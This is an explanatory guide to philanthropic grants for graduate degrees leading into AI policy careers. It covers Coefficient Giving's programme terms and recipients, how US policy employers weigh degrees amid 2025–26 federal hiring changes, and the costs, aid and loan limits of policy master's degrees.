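# Grants for master's and PhD degrees as a route into AI governance and policy

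## What do the grants pay for, and who gets them?

Some philanthropic funders pay tuition and living costs for people who want a master's degree or a PhD to prepare for work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The best-known programme is the career development and transition funding of Coefficient Giving, a US funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The programme gives individuals money for degrees, other study and training, and career changes.

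AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and the work of making them. People do this work in government departments, legislatures, think tanks, research groups and AI companies. 80,000 Hours' guide *AI policy and strategy research* lists typical questions, such as how a government should regulate the most advanced models and which tests a developer should have to run before releasing one. It gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank whose researchers began working on AI export controls in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. They later testified to Congress about controls on AI hardware, and the centre's founding director later advised the president on technology and national security.

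80,000 Hours is a non-profit that publishes career advice for people who want to work on large global problems. Much of its advice depends on the idea of career capital, its term for the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that help a person get and do later jobs. A degree is one way to build career capital. The alternative is direct work, which here means taking a job, fellowship or internship in AI policy instead of studying first.

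80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Coefficient Giving, which makes grants, are not independent of each other. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts Coefficient Giving's donations at over £20 million, out of about £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026. 80,000 Hours openly calls Coefficient Giving "our main funder" and also lists it among the best places to do AI policy research. Coefficient Giving, in turn, refers applicants to an 80,000 Hours list for examples of promising careers. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but when both organisations favour a route into the field, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

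Coefficient Giving pays for people's education as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide. It concentrates on advanced AI and biotechnology. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which describes the fund that covers this work, it argues that few people work full-time on preventing such harms and that the work attracts little money, so adding capable people is a way of reducing the risk. Writing as Open Philanthropy, the team also described its work in this area as mostly finding and supporting people who are, or might become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees." That goal is wider than filling government posts, which matters when judging what the grants have achieved.

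### From AI policy scholarships to a general programme

The first grants were specifically for AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records $593,540 in scholarships, awarded in March 2020, for people who wanted to pursue or explore careers in that field. Open Philanthropy made some offers before the candidates knew whether a graduate school would admit them, then waited for the admissions decisions.

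A broader early-career programme followed on August 31, 2020, according to *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving. It covered anything that might improve the long-term future, not just AI policy. *Open Philanthropy’s Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, a notice for a later application round, describes support "primarily in the form of funding for graduate study".

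Open Philanthropy later gave the programme its present name, opened it to people at any career stage and merged a separate biosecurity scholarship into it. It also listed other things it would pay for, including unpaid internships, independent study, postdocs, professional certificates and online courses, though it had already been funding such things. It said its view of degree grants had not changed and that it expected graduate study to remain a large fraction of what it funded.

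So someone who wants to study policy now applies to the same programme as a software engineer who wants three months to earn information security certificates, or a biologist who wants four months to learn about screening DNA orders. Policy students are clearly still welcome, since one of the example applicants in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* wants to attend law school or take a master of public policy (MPP) in order to work in government.

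### Applying

Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each. They also submit an approximate budget of up to half a page, a CV of up to two pages and transcripts from any university study, and answer a few further questions on the form. Staff may ask for more information, consult outside advisers or hold a brief video interview. Coefficient Giving assesses applications as they arrive, so there is no deadline. It aims to review each within six weeks but does not promise to. Applicants who need a faster answer can ask for one on the form.

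People usually have to apply for funding before they know which universities will admit them, so one application can cover several programmes that lead to the same career. For example, someone applying to law schools and MPP courses with a career in public policy in mind sends a single application and explains the options in the proposal and budget. Applicants send two applications if they are choosing between programmes that lead to quite different careers, such as policy school and a history PhD.

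Applicants may live in any country. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, as of September 2025, included a footnote that the funder might decline to make an award where it could not comply with local law. The 2026 terms omit the footnote, but the legal constraint probably still applies.

### What the funder looks for

Coefficient Giving wants to fund people whose careers could help reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future, which the 2025 terms defined as the course of civilisation over millions of years or more. It is most interested in applicants who have already thought hard about these subjects. The grants are not meant for technology policy in general, so a student whose interest in AI is copyright or consumer protection would have to show a connection to much larger harms.

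Next, the candidate has to explain how the degree fits into a plan, first by showing how it leads to a particular kind of career, and then how that career would reduce the risk. Many applicants will find the second step harder, and a gap in the reasoning is hard to hide in 250 words. Coefficient Giving accepts that the plan may be uncertain or even unlikely to work out, but looks for evidence that the candidate has examined it critically and in some detail.

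The most important condition is that applicants cannot otherwise find enough funding, or have found funding that comes with significant restrictions. A doctoral student whose stipend requires heavy teaching, or ties the research to a supervisor's project, can therefore still make a case. A student with an equivalent award and no such restrictions may be refused, however promising the application. Candidates who can get the same money from a university or a government scholarship should expect to be told to take it.

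Coefficient Giving says it will fund every application above its general bar, with no minimum or maximum number, so candidates do not compete for a fixed set of places. Outsiders will find it hard to tell where that bar is.

### Conditions after the award

Since September 2025, Coefficient Giving has cut the proposal and personal statement from 500 words each to 250 and added a reporting rule. Recipients must now report any other income during the grant period, including paid work, fellowships and other grants, and those on degree courses must also report changes in their enrolment. The funder may then change the amount or length of the grant. A master's student who gets a paid summer job in a policy office should therefore ask how it will affect the grant before spending the salary.

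Grants are one-off by default, so it would be unwise to leave a job assuming that a second year's funding will follow the first. A person can win a second grant for a different purpose, as one of the recipients below did, but that takes a new application. Before the name change, programme staff said most grant periods were shorter than a year, with PhDs the main exception that came to mind. If that is still true, two-year master's degrees are a minority of the grants by number, though not necessarily by value.

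In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for "the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety and also makes career grants. Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions. The notice was still up on July 2, and it is unclear whether the joint review has since ended. The programme continued, and Coefficient Giving advertised it in the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) that July and again some time after September 8, when it published its *Request for Proposals* (2026) for new global health funds.

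BlueDot Impact, which reviews applications jointly with Coefficient Giving, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 for full-time moves into AI safety or biosecurity. Under its terms of November 18, 2026, it decides in about two weeks. Its answer on whether it funds a master's or a PhD is "Generally, no", because it considers a degree a less direct route to useful work for most people, though it allows exceptions. It also cannot send money to some countries, including India and China. BlueDot's terms do not mention the joint review, and they do not bind Coefficient Giving, which has much the same goals but still lists graduate study first among the things it supports.

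### How much money

Open Philanthropy put its support for career development and transition plans in 2022–2024 at $6,725,013, a figure it updated in April 2025. This total covers every activity the programme supports, from doctorates to a few months of independent study, and every cause, including biosecurity. Open Philanthropy does not break it down, so it doesn't show how much went to AI policy degrees.

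Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives a smaller figure, $5,041,645, for the same three years. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has long been Coefficient Giving's main partner. Its figure is an earlier version of the same running total, from October 2024, so adding the two figures together would count the same money twice. A later update added about $1.7 million.

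Open Philanthropy lists the early-career programme's grants separately, under the title *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. It awarded about $1,766,373 over two years in February 2021 and about $4,830,145 over two years in February 2022. It is unclear whether the 2022–2024 total includes the second award. Together with the 2020 scholarships, the listed grants come to roughly $9.1 million if it does and $13.9 million if it does not. Even the higher figure is only about a third of one percent of the more than $4 billion that the funder says it has directed since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

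The whole $6.7 million would have paid for roughly 29 doctorates at $230,000 each. That rate comes from a separate fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning, for which Open Philanthropy set aside about $2.3 million over five years to support ten people in 2020. A one-year master's costs far less, so the number of degrees could be higher, but the programme could not have put hundreds of people through graduate school.

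### Who has received grants, and what came of it

Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients, two of whom received funding for a degree. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer by background, received his first grant in early 2020 to move into AI governance research. He spent six months at what is now the Institute for Law and AI and another six with a research team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In late 2021 he received a second grant for a PhD on law and AI at the University of Cambridge. Alongside his PhD, he works for the ILINA programme, which trains people in Africa for AI governance research and also receives funding from Coefficient Giving.

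Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to move into AI safety after taking one of BlueDot's courses. The grant let her leave her job, spend a summer preparing and take a master's in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well language models resist attempts to get round their safeguards. After that she joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she has tested advanced models before their release. She now looks for signs of misalignment in them (goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend).

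The grants in the other two profiles had different uses. Robi Rahman was already finishing a master's in data science at Harvard when a grant paid for four months of part-time study and internships. Bryce Cai's grant covered living expenses during a career change that led to a job at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

These are good careers, and the money very likely helped. But the funder chose both the recipients and which of their stories to tell. Applicants who can persuade a demanding grantmaker that they have the ability and a serious plan would often do well without a grant, and recipients whose plans came to nothing are unlikely to appear on a page meant to attract applicants. Souly, for example, took a BlueDot course, studied for a summer, did a degree, published some research and interned at a well-known laboratory between leaving Microsoft and joining the British government.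 Nobody can tell from the outcome alone which of these the institute was hiring for.

The recipients' own estimates of the grants' effect are fairly modest. Abungu says that without the grant he would probably have had to do other work to finance his PhD. If so, the grant gave him more time and attention for a doctorate that he might have done anyway. Cai thinks his move would have come several months later without the grant. The rule that the money must make a difference is some evidence that the grants changed things, since it screens out people with equivalent funding. But it only tests applicants' finances when they apply, which doesn't show where their careers would have gone without a grant.

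A fairer test would compare people just above the funding bar with people just below it a few years later. The programme's page cites no such study or any other evaluation, and it doesn't give an acceptance rate or the number of degree grants. Coefficient Giving has published more about its other funding. For the machine learning fellowship, Open Philanthropy reported more than 380 applicants for ten places, an acceptance rate below 3%. Coefficient Giving reported that its 2026 call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers drew 474 applications, of which 111 reached a second stage. It also published a modelled social return, which it called early and uncertain. Comparable figures for the individual grants would help applicants.

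Job placements would not settle the matter either. Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may be useless. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is hard to tell whether a given piece of research influenced it.

The four cases also include no one who took an MPP or went to law school in order to enter government, although the funder describes that route to prospective policy applicants. Only Abungu received a grant for a degree in AI governance, and his is a research doctorate. Souly works for a government, but as a technical researcher with a technical degree.

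## Which AI policy jobs require or reward a graduate degree?

Federal agencies and think tanks in Washington, DC, care most about graduate degrees, and congressional offices care least. This ranking comes from *US policy master's degrees*, an 80,000 Hours guide that draws on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals and the experience of people who have worked in Washington for several years. The guide predates the Trump administration's changes to federal hiring, and some of its advice on agencies is now out of date.

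80,000 Hours recommends thinking beyond the first job. Policy staff often move between agencies, think tanks, Congress and lobbying, so someone with only a bachelor's degree may do well in a congressional office but later struggle to move to an agency. Senior jobs are also more likely than junior ones to require a graduate degree. Even when an entry-level job doesn't require a graduate degree, many of the other applicants will have one. 80,000 Hours thinks this degree inflation is probably bad for society, but advises readers to take it into account.

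### Federal agencies

Most agencies rank their jobs on the General Schedule, a pay scale that runs from grade 1 to grade 15. A bachelor's degree can qualify a person for grade 5, a master's or a law degree for grade 9, and a PhD for grade 11. Relevant experience can often replace the degree. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's hiring rules, restated in *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) that candidates can qualify through at least a year of relevant experience, paid or unpaid, or through education where the standard for the job allows it.

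80,000 Hours also gives the highest qualification of federal staff at each grade, from government data whose year it does not state:

| Grade | Bachelor's degree only | Master's or equivalent | PhD or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% |
| 11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| 13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| 15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% |

Among staff who have at least a bachelor's, the proportion whose highest degree is a master's rises from about 30% at grade 9 to 36% at grade 15. The proportion with a PhD rises from 1% to 16%. Among all staff, the share with a master's more than doubles between those grades, but this overstates the case for getting one. The share with only a bachelor's also rises, because most people at grade 9 appear to have no degree, while few at grade 15 lack one. Even at grade 15, more people stopped at a bachelor's than at a master's.

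These figures cover all kinds of work, including clerical jobs and laboratory science, so they are a poor guide to policy offices. In many agencies, more than half of staff have a graduate degree. At the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, the share is almost 90%.

### The White House and Congress

Nearly nine in ten staff at the Office of Management and Budget hold a graduate degree, so a degree can hardly set a candidate apart there. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, describes White House posts as among the hardest to get. They often go to people with long-standing relationships in government or long experience in a relevant area, who arrive from senior agency jobs, through fellowships or as political appointees. Political appointees almost always need ties to the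 president's party. A degree cannot make up for lacking those ties or US citizenship, which most federal jobs require. The citizenship rule matters for Coefficient Giving's applicants, who may come from any country.

Congressional committees care more about credentials than individual members' offices do. Committee staff are more involved in writing legislation, usually have more influence on AI policy, and face more competition for their jobs. People often start in the office of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later, so a graduate degree may matter more for the second job than for the first. According to 80,000 Hours, congressional staff with a master's earn on average about $15,000 a year more than those with only a bachelor's, though some of that gap may reflect age and seniority.

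Enrolling in a graduate degree can help before the student finishes it, because many agencies, think tanks and congressional offices either take only graduate students as interns or strongly prefer them. One master's student in Washington told 80,000 Hours that the managers who hired them for two internships were pleased to get a graduate student. When the student asked about referring others, the managers were particularly interested in graduate students.

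### Think tanks and research groups

Think tanks take people with a bachelor's degree as interns and junior staff. For senior research posts they usually want at least a master's and often a PhD, although many treat a master's plus several years in government as roughly equal to a PhD.

How much a PhD matters depends heavily on the type of think tank. *The Ideas Industry*, a 2017 book by Daniel Drezner that 80,000 Hours quotes, reports that 53% of scholars held PhDs at a group of think tanks founded before 1960, compared with 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13% at those founded later. According to 80,000 Hours, this is because older think tanks tend to resemble universities without students, while many younger ones exist to promote a particular agenda and care less about academic training.

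This pattern may not hold for AI governance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and most specialist AI governance groups are young, which would put them in the 13% category, but many do the open-ended research more typical of older institutions in Drezner's figures. Applicants will learn more from a group's staff pages than from its founding date.

80,000 Hours calls earlier research experience "the single most important qualification" for research jobs in general. This experience can come from a job, an internship, university coursework or an independent project. Some research jobs require an advanced degree, and a degree that includes a lot of research is also one way to get the experience.

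80,000 Hours has also changed the emphasis of its advice on government work. *Working in US AI policy* (2019), as revised in 2023, recommended the field particularly to people who had been to, or could get into, a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. The newer 80,000 Hours guide still says that employers often require or strongly prefer a degree for senior government roles, but it adds that a job in industry or technical research that shows real knowledge of AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. This makes the case for a policy master's weaker than the ranking of employers suggests, especially for someone who already works in AI.

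### Do degrees cause promotions?

None of these figures shows that a degree causes a promotion, because the people who rose might have done so without one. 80,000 Hours suggests looking up the education of senior policymakers one admires, but warns in a footnote that people who succeed in policy were also more likely to get a good education because of their intelligence, money or parental support.

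In federal agencies, career success can also lead to a master's. Many staff take the degree after they join, often at the agency's expense, and an agency is more likely to pay for people it already plans to promote. These people appear in the table as senior officials with a master's, although their careers came first. Drezner's figures have a similar limit, since they cover who works at each kind of think tank but not the equally able applicants it rejected for lack of a PhD.

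Some evidence suggests that employers reward the certificate itself. In *Merit Matters* (2026), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, describes the "sheepskin effect": people who finish a four-year degree earn significantly more than people who leave after 3.9 years. Both groups have had almost the same teaching, so the gap is hard to explain by what they learned. It could still partly reflect personal differences between those who finish and those who leave.

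A public policy graduate of King's College London, who wrote a dissertation on AI policy and then joined the UK Civil Service, said in an online discussion that they could have joined without the degree. They thought they were probably one pay grade higher because of it, partly through experience gained during the master's and partly because they had time to apply for jobs instead of taking the first offer. They were happy with the choice and valued the research methods they had learned, but found out too late that the Civil Service will pay for an employee's master's if there is a reasonable business case. This is one person's account from a different system, and people can misjudge what would have happened to them otherwise. Still, one pay grade is a smaller gain than the American averages might lead an applicant to expect.

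### The end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme

The Presidential Management Fellows programme, the best-known federal entry route for people with new advanced degrees, no longer exists. It grew out of a programme that President Carter set up in 1977 to bring people with graduate training into public management. The fellowship accepted about 10% of applicants, and as few as 3% in recent years, according to Fields and Fernando's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025).

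On February 19, 2025, the week the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) would have named that year's finalists, President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows programme. By March, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave. In August, OPM repealed the programme's regulations in *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025). OPM put the number of remaining fellows at under 650 and argued that the government did not need a separate scheme for people with advanced degrees because agencies could hire them through existing ones. Two of those schemes remain, one for interns and one for recent graduates.

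The loss affects fairly few people. OPM estimated that about 330 fellows a year would have completed the programme, while each of the four main policy schools in Washington produces hundreds of graduates a year, most of whom would always have needed another way in. But the fellowship let new master's and PhD graduates compete only against other people with advanced degrees, and the surviving schemes do not.

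In June 2026, sixteen months after the order, 80,000 Hours still listed the fellowship among those it recommended for policy researchers. This error is a reason to check any advice on federal careers against the government's own notices.

### Hiring by test

OPM is also trying to make degrees count for less across the government. In April 2026 it dropped degree requirements for federal technology jobs (Nextgov, *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards*, 2026). It plans to review more than 600 job categories. The first review cycle began only at the end of November (Federal News Network, *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review*, 2026), so it is too early to know what will happen to policy jobs.

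Kupor told Congress in March that "almost every job" had strict degree and tenure requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Wants to End Time, Education-Based Promotions* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with OPM's own rules, which let applicants for many jobs qualify through experience instead. For those jobs, removing the degree requirement would change the formal rules very little.

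The move to testing applicants could matter more. Under OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026), agencies are to judge applicants by methods such as work samples, structured interviews and job knowledge tests, and to use these methods fully by the end of fiscal year 2028. In the first three months of 2026, 34.3% of the job announcements that OPM counted used such assessments. Policy graduates may do well in them, since a good course teaches memo writing and how agencies work. But someone who learned the same things in a congressional office should do equally well.

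### Who the government wants to hire

The federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, and it is now recruiting young people again. Kupor's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026) sets a target that at least 33% of people hired from outside government in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, should be early in their careers. This is encouraging for graduates in general, but the target also covers interns and other entry-level staff, with or without a master's. The guidance also tells agencies to reserve posts for technology specialists and, if possible, to put new jobs outside the Washington area, where most federal policy work is done.

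Technical applicants seem to have the advantage. In 2026 OPM had 3,529 pre-qualified candidates whom agencies could hire immediately, with 1,829 in technology, 928 in project management and analysis, and 772 in human resources, contracting and finance. OPM listed no separate group for policy. Its Tech Force programme, which selects software and AI specialists by technical assessment, planned to bring most recruits in at grade 13 or 14, on salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). That is at least four grades above the level a master's alone can qualify someone for. Tech Force jobs mostly involve building and running systems, so they are not a direct substitute for policy posts, but the programme is consistent with 80,000 Hours' view that proven knowledge of the technology can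 be worth more than a general policy degree.

### Less secure senior posts

A degree may help someone reach a senior policy job, but some of those jobs are now less secure. On June 3, 2026, President Trump's order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* moved about 8,000 career posts into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The category covers posts that the president considers confidential or involved in making, shaping or advocating policy. Agencies can dismiss people in these posts without the formal procedures that protect other career staff. The White House says this will let managers remove poor performers and people guilty of misconduct.

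The order does not change the qualifications for these jobs. Agencies must still fill them on merit and without regard to political affiliation, and they may move people from the recent graduates scheme into them, subject to OPM's review. But the order does shorten the expected career. People have long chosen the civil service over a political appointment partly because career staff stay when the president changes. That reason is now weaker for anyone who spends two years and a large sum preparing for one of these jobs.

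Applicants may also find it hard to tell which jobs are affected. In July, Wagner's *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (2026) described the public documentation as scant. Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026) reported that the State Department, which handles AI diplomacy, was looking for more posts to reclassify in August. A lawsuit against the underlying OPM rule was still pending in October. Justice Connection (2026), a group that filed a brief against the rule, argues that the rule would let agencies fire career staff for their political beliefs and says it could eventually cover tens of thousands of people.

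## Which degree suits which career, and what does it cost?

For most people who want a career in US policy, 80,000 Hours recommends a policy master's (a professional degree in public policy, public administration, international affairs or security studies). It argues that the degree is usually quicker and cheaper than law school or a PhD, is easier to combine with a job and teaches what policy staff do. Law degrees, PhDs and technical degrees suit people with narrower aims.

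| Degree | Usual length in the US | Main content | Workload | Jobs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy or administration (MPP, MPA) | 2 years | Economics, statistics, management, mostly domestic policy | Moderate | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| International affairs or security studies | 2 years | International relations, history, military affairs | Often lighter | Defence, diplomacy, intelligence, technology security |
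| Law (JD) | 3 years | Legal reasoning, courts, legislation | Heavy, above all in the first year | Government lawyer, legal advocacy, senior policy posts |
| PhD | 5–6 years | Research methods and a thesis | Heavy, often with teaching | Senior think tank research, science funding, universities |
| Technical master's, such as machine learning | About 2 years | Mathematics, programming, experiments | Heavy | Technical AI safety, model testing, some technology policy |

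Universities use the titles of policy degrees loosely, so a program's course list is a better guide than its title. Chris Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago's policy school quoted by 80,000 Hours, sees no systematic difference between an MPA, an MPP and a master of international affairs. At Georgetown University in Washington, the MPP requires 48 credits of coursework and the master's in security studies requires 36, though both degrees take the same amount of time.

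### When another degree makes more sense

80,000 Hours suggests law school for people who want to be government lawyers or shape policy through legal advocacy, provided they can get into a top school and enjoy the subject. A law degree gives them a well-paid profession to fall back on. But many law students report spending 50 to 60 hours a week on coursework in their first year, and highly ranked private schools were already charging nearly $70,000 a year in 2021. Some universities offer a law degree and a policy master's together, but 80,000 Hours advises most people against this because one graduate degree is generally enough to get a policy job.

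A PhD makes sense for someone who might want an academic career or is aiming for a job that requires the degree. The case for doing one is stronger if the thesis can address a useful policy question. In the US, people who want a PhD are normally better off skipping the master's, since the doctorate begins with one or two years of courses that cover similar material. In Europe, students usually take a master's first and then spend three or four years on the PhD.

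80,000 Hours does not generally recommend a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to people who want it only as a way into policy, because these degrees take a lot of time and are designed for other careers. Coefficient Giving does fund master's degrees and PhDs in machine learning, but its example is a student who wants to do technical research on reducing AI risks. An applicant who wanted the same degree to become a policy adviser would need to explain their choice more fully.

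The advice against technical degrees seems weaker for AI than for other policy areas because federal recruiters are now so keen on technical skills. It still seems right for people who don't want to do technical work, since they would spend two hard years on a subject they plan to leave. Fellowships such as TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, offer people who already have a technical degree a way into policy without a second degree.

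### The case for studying in Washington

80,000 Hours advises people who want to work in the federal government to study in Washington, and says Georgetown's master's in security studies is probably the best choice for many of its readers. The main attraction is that students can hold a policy job during the degree. 80,000 Hours estimates that more than 80% of Georgetown's security studies students work or intern alongside their courses, often full-time. At Harvard's Kennedy School, which offers few evening classes, most students work part-time but very few work full-time.

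The 80% figure predates the federal job cuts of 2025, so it may now be too high. The guide describes the classes as evening-only, but Georgetown University's *Master of Arts in Security Studies* puts "the majority" of them in the evening. The degree takes one and a half to two years full-time or two to three years part-time, and students can switch between the two each semester.

Washington schools employ many working officials as part-time teachers and have thousands of former students in the city's policy offices. Among congressional staff with a graduate degree in 2019, four of the five most common schools were in Washington. This is limited evidence that studying there helps more, partly because the programs differ in size. Georgetown admits about 200 security studies students a year, while Yale's policy master's takes about 35, so Georgetown would have more graduates in Congress even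 if both degrees worked equally well. People who already want to work in Washington are also more likely to study there. The chance to work during the degree is a better reason to choose a Washington school, because it changes what a student can do in those two years.

People with Washington experience who reviewed the guide disagreed about whether a school's location matters more than its name. Blattman would usually choose whichever elite school offered the most money, and doubts that even Harvard's name is worth $50,000 to $100,000 of debt.

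### Tuition

The guide's tuition figures are mostly for 2023–24. The current figures below come from Georgetown University's *Admissions and Tuition* and *2026-27 Graduate Program Cost of Attendance*, and from *Tuition and Fees* by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA).

| Degree | Total tuition in the guide | Total at 2026–27 rates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
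| Georgetown, security studies | About $88,300 | $99,288 | 12% |
| Georgetown, public policy | About $113,000 | $124,848 | 10% |
| Columbia, international affairs | About $131,100 | $148,440 | 13% |

The current totals assume that tuition stays the same for the second year, but it will probably rise. Columbia SIPA expects an increase of about 4% for 2027–28. The master's in international relations at Johns Hopkins, the other Washington school that 80,000 Hours rates most highly, cost $119,900 in 2023–24. If its price has risen at the same pace as the three in the table, it now costs roughly $132,000 to $136,000.

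Princeton and Yale charge no tuition for their main policy master's degrees. *Policy school can be a really good deal*, by Anschell, an applicant who worked at Open Philanthropy, reports that Princeton also pays for healthcare and gives students $35,000 a year to live on, plus $850 a week if they take an unpaid summer internship. Yale pays for healthcare and gives up to $27,000 a year. Both programs are small and hard to get into, but neither university charged an application fee when Anschell applied.

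### A worked example

A grant application needs a budget, which is the money a student has to find. This can be very different from the degree's economic cost, which is how much poorer the degree makes the student compared with staying in work.

A student who takes 18 credits a year on Georgetown University's two-year security studies degree would face costs of $84,653 in 2026–27, before any discount. Georgetown puts tuition and fees, including health insurance, at $54,483, and living and other costs at $30,170. This example assumes that prices stay the same in the second year and that the university gives the student 25% off tuition. It also assumes that the student leaves a job paying $60,000 a year after tax, and earns $20,000 a year after tax from part-time work and a summer internship. Readers can replace these pay figures with their own.

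| Over two years | Grant budget | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition and fees | $108,966 | $108,966 |
| University aid | −$24,822 | −$24,822 |
| Living and other costs | $60,340 | Not counted |
| Pay forgone | Not counted | $120,000 |
| Pay earned while studying | Not counted | −$40,000 |
| **Total** | **$144,484** | **$164,144** |

The economic cost leaves out rent and food because the student would have to pay for them anyway. The grant budget covers living costs only for the autumn and spring semesters, so this student would have to live on the internship pay in the summer.

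A student who kept the $60,000 job and took evening and summer classes could still finish in two years, and with the same aid the economic cost would fall to about $84,000. The chance to keep working is the strongest financial argument for a Washington school.

That plan is harder to combine with a grant. If the funder paid the whole $144,484, the student in the table would end the two years about $20,000 worse off than if they had stayed in work. If the funder deducted the $40,000 of reported earnings, the loss would be about $60,000. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, the 2025 rules for degree grants, a student who switched to part-time study would normally get the same money over a longer period, and one who finished early would normally have to return part of it.

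### Why a full scholarship weakens a grant application

Suppose Princeton admits the same student. Its stipend of $35,000 a year is more than Georgetown's estimate of living costs, so a grant would have little or nothing left to cover. The student would give up $120,000 in pay and receive $70,000 in stipends, so the degree would cost them about $50,000 before any other earnings. But Coefficient Giving may turn the student down, because its programme requires that its money make a difference and doesn't count lost pay when judging this.

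A scholarship for tuition alone at Georgetown would leave about $70,000 of fees and living costs over two years, which a grant could reasonably cover. By default, Open Philanthropy did not let students hold two awards for the same expenses, but tuition and living costs are different expenses. Students had to report awards above $1,000 for either one, including pay for research or teaching assistant work.

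### University aid and other scholarships

Georgetown University has given merit aid to about 30% of incoming security studies students, mostly covering between 12.5% and 40% of tuition. Most students therefore don't get the aid assumed in the example. Without it, both totals in the table would be about $25,000 higher.

Tuition rates are fixed, but aid is often negotiable. 80,000 Hours knows of at least six Georgetown security studies students who asked for more and got an extra 12.5% to 15% of tuition. One went from 25% to 40% after showing the university offers from other schools. Anschell describes a friend who used an offer of full tuition and $35,000 a year from Howard University to get a matching amount elsewhere. A polite request carries almost no risk, since schools do not withdraw a place because someone asked. These examples are all successes, though, so they are little help in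 estimating how often people ask and get nothing.

Some aid comes with a job. In 2024–25, the *Tech & Public Policy Scholars Program* at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy offered up to seven students as much as $35,000 towards tuition and 10 to 20 hours a week of paid research at $22 an hour. Students can also work for a university and study there part-time, since about 90% of universities pay at least part of their employees' graduate tuition. At Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, a person could do AI policy research while the university helped pay for their degree.

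Several federal agencies pay for degrees in return for a period of service:

- CyberCorps covers tuition and, according to 80,000 Hours, pays graduate students $34,000 a year. They then work in government cybersecurity for as long as they held the scholarship.
- The State Department's Rangel and Pickering fellowships fund a two-year master's and require five years as a diplomat.
- The Defense Department's SMART scholarship pays for STEM degrees only and requires a year of service for each year of funding.

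People who leave early may have to repay some or all of the money. Given the 2025 job cuts, applicants should also ask what happens if the agency has no post for them when they graduate.

Most US PhDs are fully funded. The university pays the tuition and provides a fellowship to live on, a paid teaching job or both. Students can often leave with a master's after about two years, but 80,000 Hours warns that enrolling with the intention of leaving early may be unethical. The early courses also mostly teach research methods that policy staff may not need.

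The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* supports doctoral research on how AI systems with different goals can cooperate. The 2027 round pays no tuition or living stipend, but it offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, which is useful to a student who already has funding. Because the money covers research costs, it probably wouldn't conflict with a grant for tuition or rent. Applications are due by December 20, 2026.

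### Federal loans since July 2026

New graduate students can now borrow much less from the federal government. The U.S. Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education* (2026), the final rule that carries out a July 2025 law, sets new limits on graduate loans and phases out Grad PLUS, a federal loan that let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of a degree.

Grand Valley State University's *New U.S. Department of Education Rule Related to Student Loans* (2026) gives the loan limits for most graduate students as $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total. Students on "professional" degrees can borrow up to $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. The American Council on Education's *Education Department’s Final Rule on Financial Aid Locks in Restrictive Graduate Loan Limits* (2026) lists the 11 fields that the rule counts as professional, which include law but not public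 policy.

Federal loans of $20,500 a year would cover about a quarter of the Georgetown student's yearly cost before aid. Over two years, they would cover $41,000 of the $144,484 budget, and the student would need more than $103,000 from savings, earnings, private loans or a grant. A law student can borrow more than twice as much each year, so a policy master's may be harder to finance even if it costs less.

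Some current students can still use Grad PLUS. According to *Federal Student Aid Changes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, by NASFAA, the association of university financial aid officers, they must have been enrolled in the same program on June 30, 2026 and have taken a federal Direct Loan for it before July 1. They can keep borrowing for three academic years or until they were due to finish, whichever comes first. The 80,000 Hours guide and Georgetown University still mention Grad PLUS as a source of funding, which is out of date for anyone starting now.

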